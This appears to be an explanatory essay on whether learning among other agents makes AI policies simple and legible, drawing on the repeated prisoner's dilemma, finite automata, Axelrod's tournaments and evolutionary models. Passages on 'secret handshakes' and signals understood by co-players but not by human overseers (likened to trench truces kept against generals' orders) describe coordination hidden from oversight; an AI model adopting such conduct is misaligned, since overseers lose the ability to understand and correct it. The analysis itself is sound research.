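# Whether learning among other agents makes AI policies simple and legible

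## Repeated games, learning agents, and what simple and legible mean

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that act and learn among other agents. A bidding program competes with other bidding programs, and an assistant that negotiates a contract may face another company's assistant. Developers also arrange such encounters deliberately. The simplest way is self-play, in which they train an agent against or alongside copies of itself. In all these settings, an agent's reward depends partly on its co-players, the other agents in the game, whether partners or rivals. Co-players therefore affect which behaviour training reinforces.

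Training shapes an agent's policy, which is a complete rule for what the agent does after every possible history. Game theorists call this a strategy. Researchers disagree about whether learning among other agents pushes policies toward short, readable rules or toward intricate, opaque ones. Much of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This game is very different from a contract negotiation, but it is small enough that people can write out whole policies and count their parts.

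### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. The Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the manual for a software library that runs such games, gives the story in prison years. If both cooperate, each serves two years; if both defect, each serves four. If only one defects, the defector walks free and the other serves five. Subtracting the years from five gives the usual payoffs, with the row player's first:

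| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 the sucker's payoff. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) defines the game by the condition T > R > P > S, so any numbers in that order will work. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

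Repeating a game changes the incentives because players can punish a defection in later rounds. The incentives also depend on whether the players know when the game ends. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Nothing in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this by making the end uncertain. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

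Suppose both players use grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, punishes defection more mildly, so it needs a longer game to sustain cooperation. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which yields 5/(1 − δ²) and is better than steady cooperation unless δ ≥ 2/3, or at least three rounds on average. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is therefore better against grim trigger (7.5, versus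 6.5 for defecting), but alternating is better against Tit for Tat (7.81, versus 7.5 for cooperating).

The same number appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. It is called the discount factor, and it sets the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one's. Garrido-Merchán argues that an experimenter who finds defection at a discount factor of 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold of 1/2 and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

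For the payoffs above, the folk theorem implies that if the players are patient enough, every feasible pair of average payoffs giving each player more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. That includes (3, 3), but also (4.3, 1.01). We therefore can't tell from equilibrium alone whether the policies that survive will be plain or devious. Any answer has to come from the process that selects among the equilibria.

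### Strategies as small machines

The set of strategies is enormous even here. Neyman observes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a dilemma of a hundred rounds, the number of strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. To compare strategies by complexity, theorists write them as finite automata. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. One rule assigns a move to each state, and another determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's move. Rubinstein measured complexity by the number of states and subtracted a tiny amount from a player's payoff for each one.

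| Strategy | States | Starting move | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | Cooperate | Same state | Same state |
| Always defect | 1 | Defect | Same state | Same state |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | Cooperate | Go to the cooperating state | Go to the defecting state |
| Grim trigger | 2 | Cooperate | Same state | Go to the defecting state and stay there |

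A player with only one state ignores the history, so the only equilibrium of this game it can take part in is permanent defection. One-state policies are therefore either exploitable or hostile. Two states, or one bit of memory, are enough for Tit for Tat or grim trigger. Finer distinctions take more states. For example, a strategy that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then returns to cooperating needs at least four.

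Simplicity can also be measured by memory depth, the number of past rounds a player must know to choose the next move. Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found no close connection between memory depth and the number of states. Tit for Tat has a memory depth of one. It takes two states in Rubinstein's notation but only one in theirs, which attaches moves to the transitions between states. They also describe a two-state machine with infinite memory depth. In one state it cooperates whatever the opponent has just done, in the other it copies the opponent's last move, and it switches states every time the opponent cooperates. Someone who starts watching during a long run of mutual cooperation cannot tell which state the machine is in, or therefore whether it would respond to a defection by defecting.

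### Tournaments, evolution and training as selection

A tournament is the simplest way to choose among policies. People submit strategies, every strategy plays every other, and total scores determine the ranking. Tit for Tat won both tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. The strategies do not change during a tournament, so the winner is the one that performs best against that particular set of entries.

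Evolutionary models let success feed back into the field. Strategies that earn more leave more copies, and the mix of opponents shifts as they do. The standard description is the replicator equation:

growth of a strategy's share = its present share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Two notions of stability apply here. Let u(p, q) be what strategy p earns against strategy q. Then p is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy q, either u(p, p) > u(q, p), or the two are equal and u(p, q) > u(q, q). Once such a strategy is common, it drives out any rare alternative. Neutral stability only requires u(p, q) ≥ u(q, q) in the second case, so a rare alternative cannot do better, but it may do equally well and spread by chance. García and van Veelen report that, with enough repetition, the prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies and no evolutionarily stable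 one.

That gap can let defectors invade a population of Tit for Tat players in two steps, which theorists call an indirect invasion. Let δ be 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. In a population of Tit for Tat players, everyone earns 30 a game. A player who always cooperates also earns 30, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. A player who always defects earns only 14 against Tit for Tat (5 once, then 1 for nine rounds) but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, a rare defector earns more than 30 and multiplies.

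The same mathematics can describe evolution and reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning alters one agent instead of breeding many. If a strategy's share of the population is treated as the probability that a single learner chooses it, the replicator equation also describes the learner for some simple learning rules. Börgers and Sarin proved this in 1997, in a result Garrido-Merchán restates, for a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it has just earned. As the learning steps shrink, the learner's path over any fixed stretch of time approaches that of the replicator equation. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) made small random changes to a single neural network and accepted or rejected each one according to its effect on the network's error. On average, this amounts to gradient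 descent, the standard method of training. The equivalence does not extend to more elaborate schemes, such as those that mutate whole populations of communicating networks.

Gradient training and selection are alike only up to a point, and the difference matters for interpreting the experiments. Gradient training changes one network, whereas selection changes the shares of many policies in a population. A rare strategy in a population still works fully and can multiply as soon as conditions favour it, but a network revives a neglected action much more slowly because of how its probabilities are calculated. A network usually produces a raw score for each action, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A derivation in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that policy gradient, a common training method, changes each score by the action's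 probability times its advantage over the average. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but the replicator equation applies the change directly to the probabilities. In the network, the change still has to pass through the softmax, which multiplies by the action's probability a second time. If a network takes one action once in a hundred rounds and an equally advantageous action half the time, the rarer action's score changes by a fiftieth as much.

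*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this can hurt a learner's performance. The learner played a matching game against an opponent who chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When the learner was also given a third action that always lost, the shortfall of ordinary policy gradient against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation stayed constant. So a result about evolving populations may be right about the direction in which trained networks change but wrong about the speed, especially when a network has settled on one habit and its co-players then change.

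Learning becomes more complicated when co-players are learning too. Against a fixed Tit for Tat opponent, a learner only has to work out what to do when the opponent is about to cooperate and when it is about to defect. If the opponent is also learning, the best response can change as the opponent's policy changes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the mix of strategies under the replicator equation cycles forever while the average payoff stays at zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would wrongly conclude that training had settled.

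### Four properties that come apart

A policy is *simple* if it has a short description, for instance because it has few states or uses little memory. It is *predictable* if someone who has watched it can forecast what it will do next. It is *legible* if a given observer can work out the rule or aim behind its behaviour. It is *interpretable inside* if someone who examines the system's internals can see how they produce that behaviour.

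The distinction between predictable and legible behaviour comes from robotics. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) collects definitions in which behaviour is legible if it reveals the agent's objective to a person weighing several possible goals, and predictable if a person who sees how it begins can complete it correctly. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) stress in *Explicability?* that both depend on the observer's model of the agent and on how much the observer can compute.

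A policy that tosses a fair coin every round is about as simple as a policy can be, but nobody can predict its next move better than chance. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives figures for a biased coin that lands on one side two times in three. The process needs only one state and has a structural complexity of zero bits, but each toss has about 0.918 bits of uncertainty, close to the maximum of one. The fair-coin policy is also legible in the sense that an observer can be fairly sure of its rule after a thousand rounds.

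A huge neural network that cooperates in every round is the opposite case. Its behaviour is predictable, and a one-state machine could reproduce it, but an engineer who inspects the network's billions of weights may learn nothing about why it cooperates or whether a new history of play would make it stop. The state counts used in game theory measure only the simplicity of the behaviour, which is separate from the simplicity of the mechanism that produces it.

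A policy can also easily be predictable without being legible. Against a partner who never defects, unconditional cooperation, Tit for Tat and grim trigger all produce the same record of cooperation. An observer can predict the next move with confidence without knowing which strategy is being played. The strategies differ only after the partner defects, when unconditional cooperation continues to cooperate, Tit for Tat defects until the partner cooperates again, and grim trigger defects forever. All three also earn the same payoffs as long as nobody defects, which is why unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of Tit for Tat.

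### Legible to whom

An agent among other agents may be observed by at least three groups: partners, who want to coordinate with it; rivals, who want to exploit or outguess it; and human overseers, who are usually outside the game and responsible for what the agent does. The same behaviour can look different to each. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) compares this to a footballer's feint that fools an opponent while signalling to a teammate. In its example, two factories hold two packages each, and a truck must deliver a particular two of the four, so there are six possible goals. A friendly observer can use a barcode database to tell which factory a package came from, but a hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart. If the truck loads one package from each factory, neither observer can identify the goal. If the goal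 is to deliver both packages from the first factory, and the truck loads them, the friendly observer can identify the goal, but the hostile observer cannot rule out any of the six.

A human overseer without the barcodes would be in the same position as the hostile observer, no matter how well the truck and its partner understood each other. But overseers can sometimes examine the network itself, which co-players often can't, so it matters in practice to overseers whether a policy's internals are interpretable.

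Does learning among other agents push policies toward simple and legible rules, and if so, legible to which of these observers? One view is that selection favours clear rules because partners cooperate more readily with an agent whose conduct they can understand. A second is that selection favours sophistication and secrecy because a readable agent is easier to exploit. A third is that selection has no fixed direction, and populations move among many equilibria, some simple and some complex, with the payoffs, the noise and the supply of new strategies determining how much time they spend near each.

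## The view that being understood pays

An agent can get a partner to cooperate only by making cooperation the partner's better choice, and the partner will notice this only if it can tell how the agent responds. Some people therefore expect selection to favour clear rules. They argue that a rule partners can work out scores higher than one they can't, so any process that reinforces high scores will make policies plainer. Axelrod based the best-known version of this argument on his two tournaments.

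### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980) presented his first tournament, in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, as a primer on playing the game well. He recruited mainly experts in game theory. They sent in 14 programs, and he added one that moved at random. Axelrod (1984) gives the details in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against its own copy, and Axelrod ran the contest five times. Under the usual payoffs, two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, and two that never did would score 200. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504.

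The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. JOSS, one of the others, played Tit for Tat except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In one game against Tit for Tat, it did this in round 6, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. A second unprovoked defection in round 25 locked them into mutual defection for the rest of the game. JOSS won 241 to 236, but both scores were very low.

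The second tournament had 63 programs, counting 62 entries from six countries and the random program. Each game continued with probability 0.99654 after every round, so the median game would last about 200 rounds. All the entrants had Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament and could have submitted Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Axelrod then simulated future tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew in proportion to its score. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing fastest after a thousand generations. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations and then died out along with the weak programs it exploited.

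Tit for Tat's two wins as the simplest entry are weaker evidence for simplicity than they seem. In the second tournament, short programs did no better on average than long ones, whereas niceness had a 0.58 correlation with score. Axelrod also found three rules that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. The other two were more elaborate, one borrowing its method from chess programs and the other building a statistical model of its opponent. In the second tournament, Tit for Two Tats finished 24th, and Axelrod's two examples of the statistical program finished in the bottom half. A program called TESTER exploited both kinds by defecting every other round against opponents that let it. So the tournaments show that no complex entry finished ahead of Tit for Tat in either field, not that complexity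 is a handicap in general.

### Why a clear rule can earn more

One of Axelrod's four pieces of advice to players is "Don't be too clever". Some tournament entries chose their moves by probabilistic rules so complicated that other programs could not distinguish them from random play. Axelrod explains that a player who seems to move at random also seems unresponsive, which gives others no reason to cooperate.

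The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability q in every round, whatever anyone else does. Cooperating with it earns an average of 3q points a round, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, which is q + 1 more. A player's move doesn't affect later rounds, so always defecting is the best reply. Against a coin-tosser, always defecting averages 3 points a round and always cooperating averages 1.5.

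Now suppose the co-player plays Tit for Tat. As noted earlier, alternating between defection and cooperation stops paying once δ (Axelrod's w) reaches 2/3. The same threshold rules out every other strategy. To see why, consider a player who has been cooperating and is thinking of defecting once and then making peace. The defection brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round Tit for Tat defects while the player cooperates, which brings 0 instead of 3. That round takes place with probability δ, so the expected loss is 3δ. The detour therefore fails to pay when

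3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

Tit for Tat responds only to the last move, so after the detour the game is back where it started and the same calculation applies every time. Delaying the return to cooperation doesn't help either. Another round of mutual defection earns 1 point, but the delay loses an expected 3δ points, which is at least 2 when δ is 2/3 or more. At those values of δ, no strategy, however complex, does better against Tit for Tat than steady cooperation. In much shorter games, defecting does better. At δ = 0.3, steady cooperation earns 4.3 points, always defecting 5.4 and alternating 5.5, so being understood would not help Tit for Tat.

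Most co-players fall somewhere between a coin-tosser and Tit for Tat. Let a be the probability that a co-player cooperates after one's own cooperation, and b the probability that it cooperates after one's own defection. A single defection now gains 1 + a on average and costs 3δ(a − b) in the next round, so steady cooperation is the best reply only if

3δ(a − b) ≥ 1 + a.

For Tit for Tat, a is 1 and b is 0, so the threshold is again 2/3. A co-player that returns the last move three times out of four has a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The left side is then at most 1.5 and the right side is 1.75, so some defection gives a higher payoff however long the game lasts. A policy can reciprocate most of the time and still be too erratic to make cooperation worthwhile.

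Axelrod's case for clarity covers only games in which a player benefits when the other side chooses well. He points out that hiding one's intentions is useful in a game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because any mistake the opponent makes is an advantage.

### What the co-player has to be able to do

The calculation shows what a co-player would do if it knew the rule. Axelrod lists three conditions for Tit for Tat to benefit from being understood: other players must have the possibility of meeting it in mind, recognise it easily, and easily see that they can't exploit it. A co-player that always defects meets none of these conditions, and neither does one that tosses a coin for each move. Against the coin-tosser, Tit for Tat averages 2.25 points a round, while always defecting would average 3.

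DOWNING, a statistical program in the first tournament, learned from the moves so far how likely the other player was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected. It then chose whatever promised the best long-run score. It began by assuming that both probabilities were 0.5, as if the other player were tossing a coin, so it defected in the first two rounds. Most of the nice programs reacted in ways that led to low scores for both sides. Only Tit for Tat and the runner-up, TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI, responded in ways that led DOWNING to cooperate. They gained so many points from this that the games against DOWNING largely determined the order of the top programs. This is the best evidence in the tournaments that a learnable rule scores higher, but it comes from only one learner. It also doesn't show that the rule must be simple, because the runner-up was more complex than Tit for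 Tat and DOWNING only needed a clear link between its own moves and the replies.

The particular observer must be able to detect that link. A rule that copies the co-player's move from five rounds ago punishes every defection and is easy to state, but a learner that checks only the next reply, as DOWNING did, could mistake it for noise. A learner with a longer memory would find the pattern, but it would have to keep track of many more possible histories. A rule that depends on both players' moves in the last three rounds can respond to 64 different histories, and both players will probably lose points until the learner has explored enough of them.

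An agent can also be clear to a co-player without being clear to anyone else. Axelrod quotes a British officer of the First World War who took over a quiet stretch of the front from the French. The French had never fired first but had answered every shot with two, a practice the officer called "practically a code which the enemy well understood". Soldiers on both sides kept such arrangements going for years against their own generals' orders.

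### Commitments that others can see

In economics, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) similarly argues that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided the other side understands the commitment. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet doesn't help the buyer if the seller never hears of it, so Schelling says the commitment must be "fully evident and understandable to the seller".

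Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applies the idea to character. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where trust matters, a person can gain a lot from being known to blush. Frank models which tastes people would end up with if tastes developed according to how well they helped people stick to courses of action that later look unattractive.

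*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a formal model in which a partner rewards a visibly simpler rule. In each round, player 1 receives an envelope showing how much she would gain by defecting. She chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. Suppose cooperation earns player 1 1 point a round, while defection earns her 2 points four times out of five and 10 points otherwise. If player 2 wants to continue, the relationship lasts another round with probability 0.8, so steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points. If player 1 can look without player 2 leaving, she will defect whenever the envelope shows 10. If player 2 leaves as soon as she looks, she does better to leave the envelope shut and cooperate, because defecting would earn her an average of only 0.8 × 2 +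 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points.

In general, this works when the value of the relationship is at least as large as the average temptation but smaller than the largest one. Player 2 must also lose so much from an occasional large betrayal that player 2 would do better with no partner than with one who cooperates only when temptation is low. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated evolving populations from thousands of random starting points, cooperation without looking emerged under the conditions the theory gives. Cooperation is not guaranteed, though, because permanent defection is always an equilibrium too. Player 2 also has to see both what player 1 does and how she decides. If the players were computer programs, player 2 would have to check which information player 1 used.

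Two difficulties limit how far these arguments support benign clarity. The first concerns what makes a commitment binding. *Emotions as strategic signals* rejects the game theory behind Frank's account because it amounts to "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational person can adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. If people with such a disposition can still choose when the moment comes, they do better by defecting, and if they can't, they are playing a different game. A program with a frozen policy can't reconsider in the middle of a game, but its operator can replace it. Schelling noticed the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller might pay the third party to cancel it.

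The other difficulty is that a clear policy can be hostile. Axelrod concedes that the best reputation to have is that of a bully, who defects as often as the victim will bear and never forgives a defection in return. Suppose the bully defects in a fraction f of the rounds. A victim who keeps cooperating averages 3(1 − f) points, which beats the 1 point from permanent mutual defection as long as f is below 2/3. The bully averages 3 + 2f, or up to about 4.3, compared with 3 for Tit for Tat. Axelrod answers that the reputation is hard to acquire, because an unknown bully provokes retaliation and two aspiring bullies punish each other. Similarly, two of Schelling's negotiators can end up with no deal if they commit themselves at the same time. But software may not have to fight for a reputation. If an agent could prove its policy to others, the main obstacle Axelrod describes would disappear.

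### What the view predicts for AI agents

On this view, AI agents that learn about one another should come to respond to the same behaviour in the same way, and soon enough for a co-player to connect the response with its own move. This tendency should be strongest when co-players learn fast, recognise agents they have met before and expect many more rounds. It should disappear when co-players are fixed programs that can't adapt, and reverse in games of pure conflict.

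A clear policy benefits an agent only after its co-players have worked it out and changed their behaviour. If developers train the agent in episodes too short for that, or replace its co-players before they adapt, the agent loses reward by punishing defections and never gets the benefit.

The prediction applies to behaviour that co-players can read, and extends to agents' internals only if co-players can inspect them, as in the envelope game. A human overseer may still not understand the signals, just as the generals could not rely on the arrangements in the trenches. A later section describes experiments that test part of the prediction by rewarding agents for being legible to teammates.

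### Binmore's objections

The game theorist Ken Binmore (1998), reviewing Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, credits Axelrod with showing that evolution can select among the many equilibria of a repeated game, but accepts almost none of the case for Tit for Tat. On clarity, he argues that cooperation can evolve as long as a new strategy recognises copies of itself, whether or not anyone else understands it.

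Axelrod's own account of how cooperation begins illustrates the point. At δ = 0.9, members of a population that always defects earn 10 points a game from each other. A Tit for Tat player earns 9 against a defector and 30 against another Tit for Tat player. If a small group of them meet each other in a fraction p of their games, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The defectors never learn anything about Tit for Tat. A rule that was gibberish to outsiders would spread just as well if it scored the same in both kinds of game. (The next section takes up such secret handshakes.)

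Binmore also argues that Tit for Tat's success was due in large part to which programs were entered. When the economist Bruce Linster repeated the evolutionary simulation with Axelrod's 63 programs, a mixture of strategies survived, and Tit for Tat made up only a little more than a sixth of it. Axelrod had tried six starting mixtures, and Tit for Tat came first in five. Linster varied the starting mixture systematically, and Tit for Tat came first only about a quarter of the time. He also ran the simulation with all 26 automata that have at most two states. From a wide variety of starting mixtures, grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, ended up as more than half of the population.

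Unlike the simulations described so far, Probst's later work included mutation and had no binding limit on complexity. Nice strategies such as Tit for Tat succeeded at first, then lost to what Binmore calls mean machines, which open by defecting. The simplest of these, Tat for Tit, defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects again. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects forever and earns 5 points a round. Two copies defect once and then cooperate for good, for a discounted total of 28 points each at δ = 0.9. Against Tit for Tat, it enters a three-round cycle and earns 21.8 points to Tit for Tat's 18.3. Tit for Tat earns 30 against itself, so each strategy can resist a few newcomers of the other kind. In a population of only these two, Tat for Tit takes over once its share passes about 46%. A steady supply of unconditional cooperators would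 lower that threshold.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that evolution favours niceness and forgiveness. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it favours simplicity, because grim trigger, Tat for Tit and Tit for Tat are all two-state machines. But Linster's second simulation included no machines with more than two states, so it could not have shown more complex machines winning. Probst's simulation could have shown this, and Tat for Tit is only the simplest machine of the type that won there.

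The best reply in defense of clarity is that a two-state automaton can't learn its opponent's rule, so Linster's second simulation left out the co-players that are supposed to reward a clear one. Grim trigger is a good strategy among such machines but a poor way to teach a learner, because it never cooperates again after a single experimental defection. Grim trigger scored lowest of the nice programs in Axelrod's first tournament, which did contain a learner. The reply works less well against Probst's result, because machines of unlimited size could have adapted to their opponents.

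Recognising copies is also enough only for an agent that meets many of them, or whose other co-players would defect anyway. Suppose 5% of an agent's games, again at δ = 0.9, are against its own copies. A rule that cooperates immediately with copies and ends up in mutual defection with everyone else earns 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10 = 11 points on average. Tit for Tat earns close to 30 if the strangers are learners that soon work out how it plays, but only 10.05 if they always defect, which is less than the copy-recognising rule earns.

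## The view that sophistication and secrecy pay

Axelrod's case for clarity does not cover games of pure conflict, where hiding one's intentions is useful. Binmore went further and argued that even a cooperative rule can spread when only its own copies recognise it. People who expect competition to make policies opaque build on both points. They argue that rivals will use whatever they can work out about an agent, so the most successful agents will read others well and reveal little about themselves. When some agents get better at reading others, the rest come under pressure to improve too. The economist Arthur Robson has supplied much of the formal argument.

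### What a rival gains from a forecast

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the choices are the same and loses 1 to them if the choices differ. If the matcher knows that the other player chooses heads 60% of the time, it can choose heads in every round. It then wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so the predictable player loses 0.2 a round on average.

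A matcher who doesn't know about the habit has to infer it from play, and a longer memory helps. Copying the other player's last move produces a match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), for an average gain of 0.04 a round. Choosing whichever side came up more often in the last three rounds raises the gain to about 0.06. Using the last 11 rounds raises it to 0.10, and using the last 101 raises it to 0.19, which is nearly the most the matcher can gain.

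The predictable player can stop these losses by tossing a fair coin. The matcher then wins half the rounds on average whatever it does, even if it has read the player's source code and has far more computing power, as long as it can't see the toss. So the ideal policy for this game can be described in one line, and the player loses nothing if every rival knows it. In pure conflict, an agent can lose by making predictable moves, but this alone gives it no reason to become complex.

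Complexity comes in because the coin-tosser never wins anything either. Against someone who chooses heads 60% of the time, it averages zero, while a matcher that leans towards heads makes a profit. Leaning makes the matcher predictable in turn, so it is safe only as long as the opponent doesn't notice. Training that rewards total score against a field of flawed opponents will therefore favour agents that look for flaws over agents that toss coins. (Strategies trained in large tournaments do learn to exploit weak entries, as a later section describes.)

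The coin-tosser also needs a source of randomness. A neural network that outputs probabilities has one, because the program running it draws a random number for each move. A deterministic machine has to imitate a coin with a long irregular sequence, so it does need to be complex to be unpredictable.

### The advantage of modelling others

If the player who favours heads expects the matcher to choose heads, it should switch to tails. A matcher who foresees the switch should choose tails too, and if the first player foresees that, it should go back to heads. The moves never get more complicated, since after four steps both players are back where they began. But each step requires a player to model its opponent, including the opponent's model of that player.

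Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, show when building such models is worthwhile. In their setup, players always move in the same order, but the outcomes change from game to game, and new ones keep appearing. Some players learn by trial and error and treat every unfamiliar game as a new problem. Others infer their opponents' preferences from the choices those opponents make, and use this knowledge in games they have never seen.

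Modeling another player's preferences can greatly reduce how much a player has to learn. Suppose the first player chooses between two branches, and the second player then chooses between two outcomes on that branch. With 20 possible outcomes and four places to put them, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 different games. A first player who models the second only has to learn which outcome the second player prefers in each of 190 pairs. Adding one more outcome creates 34,481 new games but only 20 new pairs.

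Robalino and Robson prove that when new outcomes arrive neither too fast nor too slowly, players who learn others' preferences and reason backwards from them take over every role, even if their sophistication slightly lowers their payoff in each game. Earlier models, such as Dale Stahl's from 1993, tended to favour less sophisticated players who happened to have the right habits. Those habits are enough when the game stays the same, so the advantage of modelling other players comes from the arrival of new outcomes.

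This is good evidence for sophistication but not for secrecy. The winning players eventually make the best choice given everyone's preferences, so an outsider who knew those preferences could predict every move. Robalino and Robson assume populations so large that no individual can influence what others learn about its role. They note that if each role had only one player, that player might choose against its own preferences to mislead the others. Agents that model each other therefore have a motive to conceal their preferences mainly when the same few keep meeting.

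The physicist Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulation is the best-known one of an arms race in the prisoner's dilemma. The economist W. Brian Arthur describes its design in his introduction to a reprint (Arthur, in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*). A fixed number of players meet one another in repeated games, in which they occasionally make mistakes. Successful strategies replicate and unsuccessful ones disappear. Mutations can change a strategy's response to a particular history or lengthen its memory of both players' moves. When memory lengthens, the strategy's table of responses is copied, so the mutant at first plays exactly as before. Later mutations can use the extra memory.

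Lindgren began with the four strategies that respond at most to the opponent's last move. The population went through long stable periods, each dominated by one strategy or a small group, that ended in rapid turnovers. Longer memories generally replaced shorter ones. Many runs arrived at strategies that used both players' moves in the last two rounds and that newcomers could not displace. These results support the idea of an arms race, but the model did not penalize longer memory. The population also started with almost the shortest memories possible, so random mutation alone would have produced some lengthening. Memories also often stopped lengthening after a few steps.

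Kuklin, Porichansky and colleagues (2019), in *The world of strategies with memory*, ran a contest without mutation. They started with all 32,768 deterministic strategies that look at no more than the opponent's last three moves, and removed the least successful in each generation. They measured a strategy's complexity by how many times one must take differences between neighbouring entries in its table of replies before only zeros are left. The winners used the full three-move memory and had the maximum complexity or close to it.

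The result is weaker than it looks, because most of the strategies entered also had long memories and complex tables. Of the 256 possible tables of replies to three moves, 240 use the oldest move, half have the maximum complexity, and another quarter are one step below it. A winner picked at random would probably have had a long memory and a complex table too. The more informative finding is that the winners tended to cooperate, so complexity did not go with hostility in this contest.

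Memory has a more lasting value when information is hidden. Robson (2003), in *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen*, analyses a zero-sum game in which one long-lived player knows the state of the world and faces a succession of short-lived opponents who don't. If the informed player acts on what it knows, anyone with a good enough record of its moves can infer that information. Robson finds that a sufficiently longer memory brings an advantage, and that this advantage does not shrink as everyone's memory grows. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The result does not imply that a slightly longer memory, such as one more remembered round, always helps.

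### Signals that only insiders recognise

Agents can also gain from being clear to some partners and opaque to everyone else. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, shows how a "secret handshake" can move a population away from a bad convention. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If everyone chooses B, a lone player who switches to A earns nothing. But a mutant could display a signal, choose A with anyone who also displays it, and choose B with everyone else. Such mutants earn 1 with the rest of the population, just as the others do, and 2 with each other, so the signal spreads until everyone chooses A.

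The prisoner's dilemma is harder because cheating pays. With the usual payoffs and a single round per game, events unfold like this:

1. Everyone defects and earns 1.
2. Mutants arrive that display a signal, cooperate with anyone else who displays it, and defect against the rest. When their share of the population is x, they earn 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. The others still earn 1, so the mutants take over.
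3. Cheats arrive that display the signal and defect anyway. They earn 5 from each mutant, while the mutants earn only 3 from one another. The cheats take over, and everyone earns 1 again.
4. The old signal is now useless, but mutants with a different signal can start the process again.

Robson analyzes the first three steps and concludes that cooperation in the one-shot game is temporary. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, add the fourth step and make the signal costly. They calculate that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. The abstract of the published version (2001) uses the more cautious phrase "a positive fraction of the time". In this model a signal is useful only until cheats learn to copy it, so by the time an observer has decoded one, the population may have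 moved on to another.

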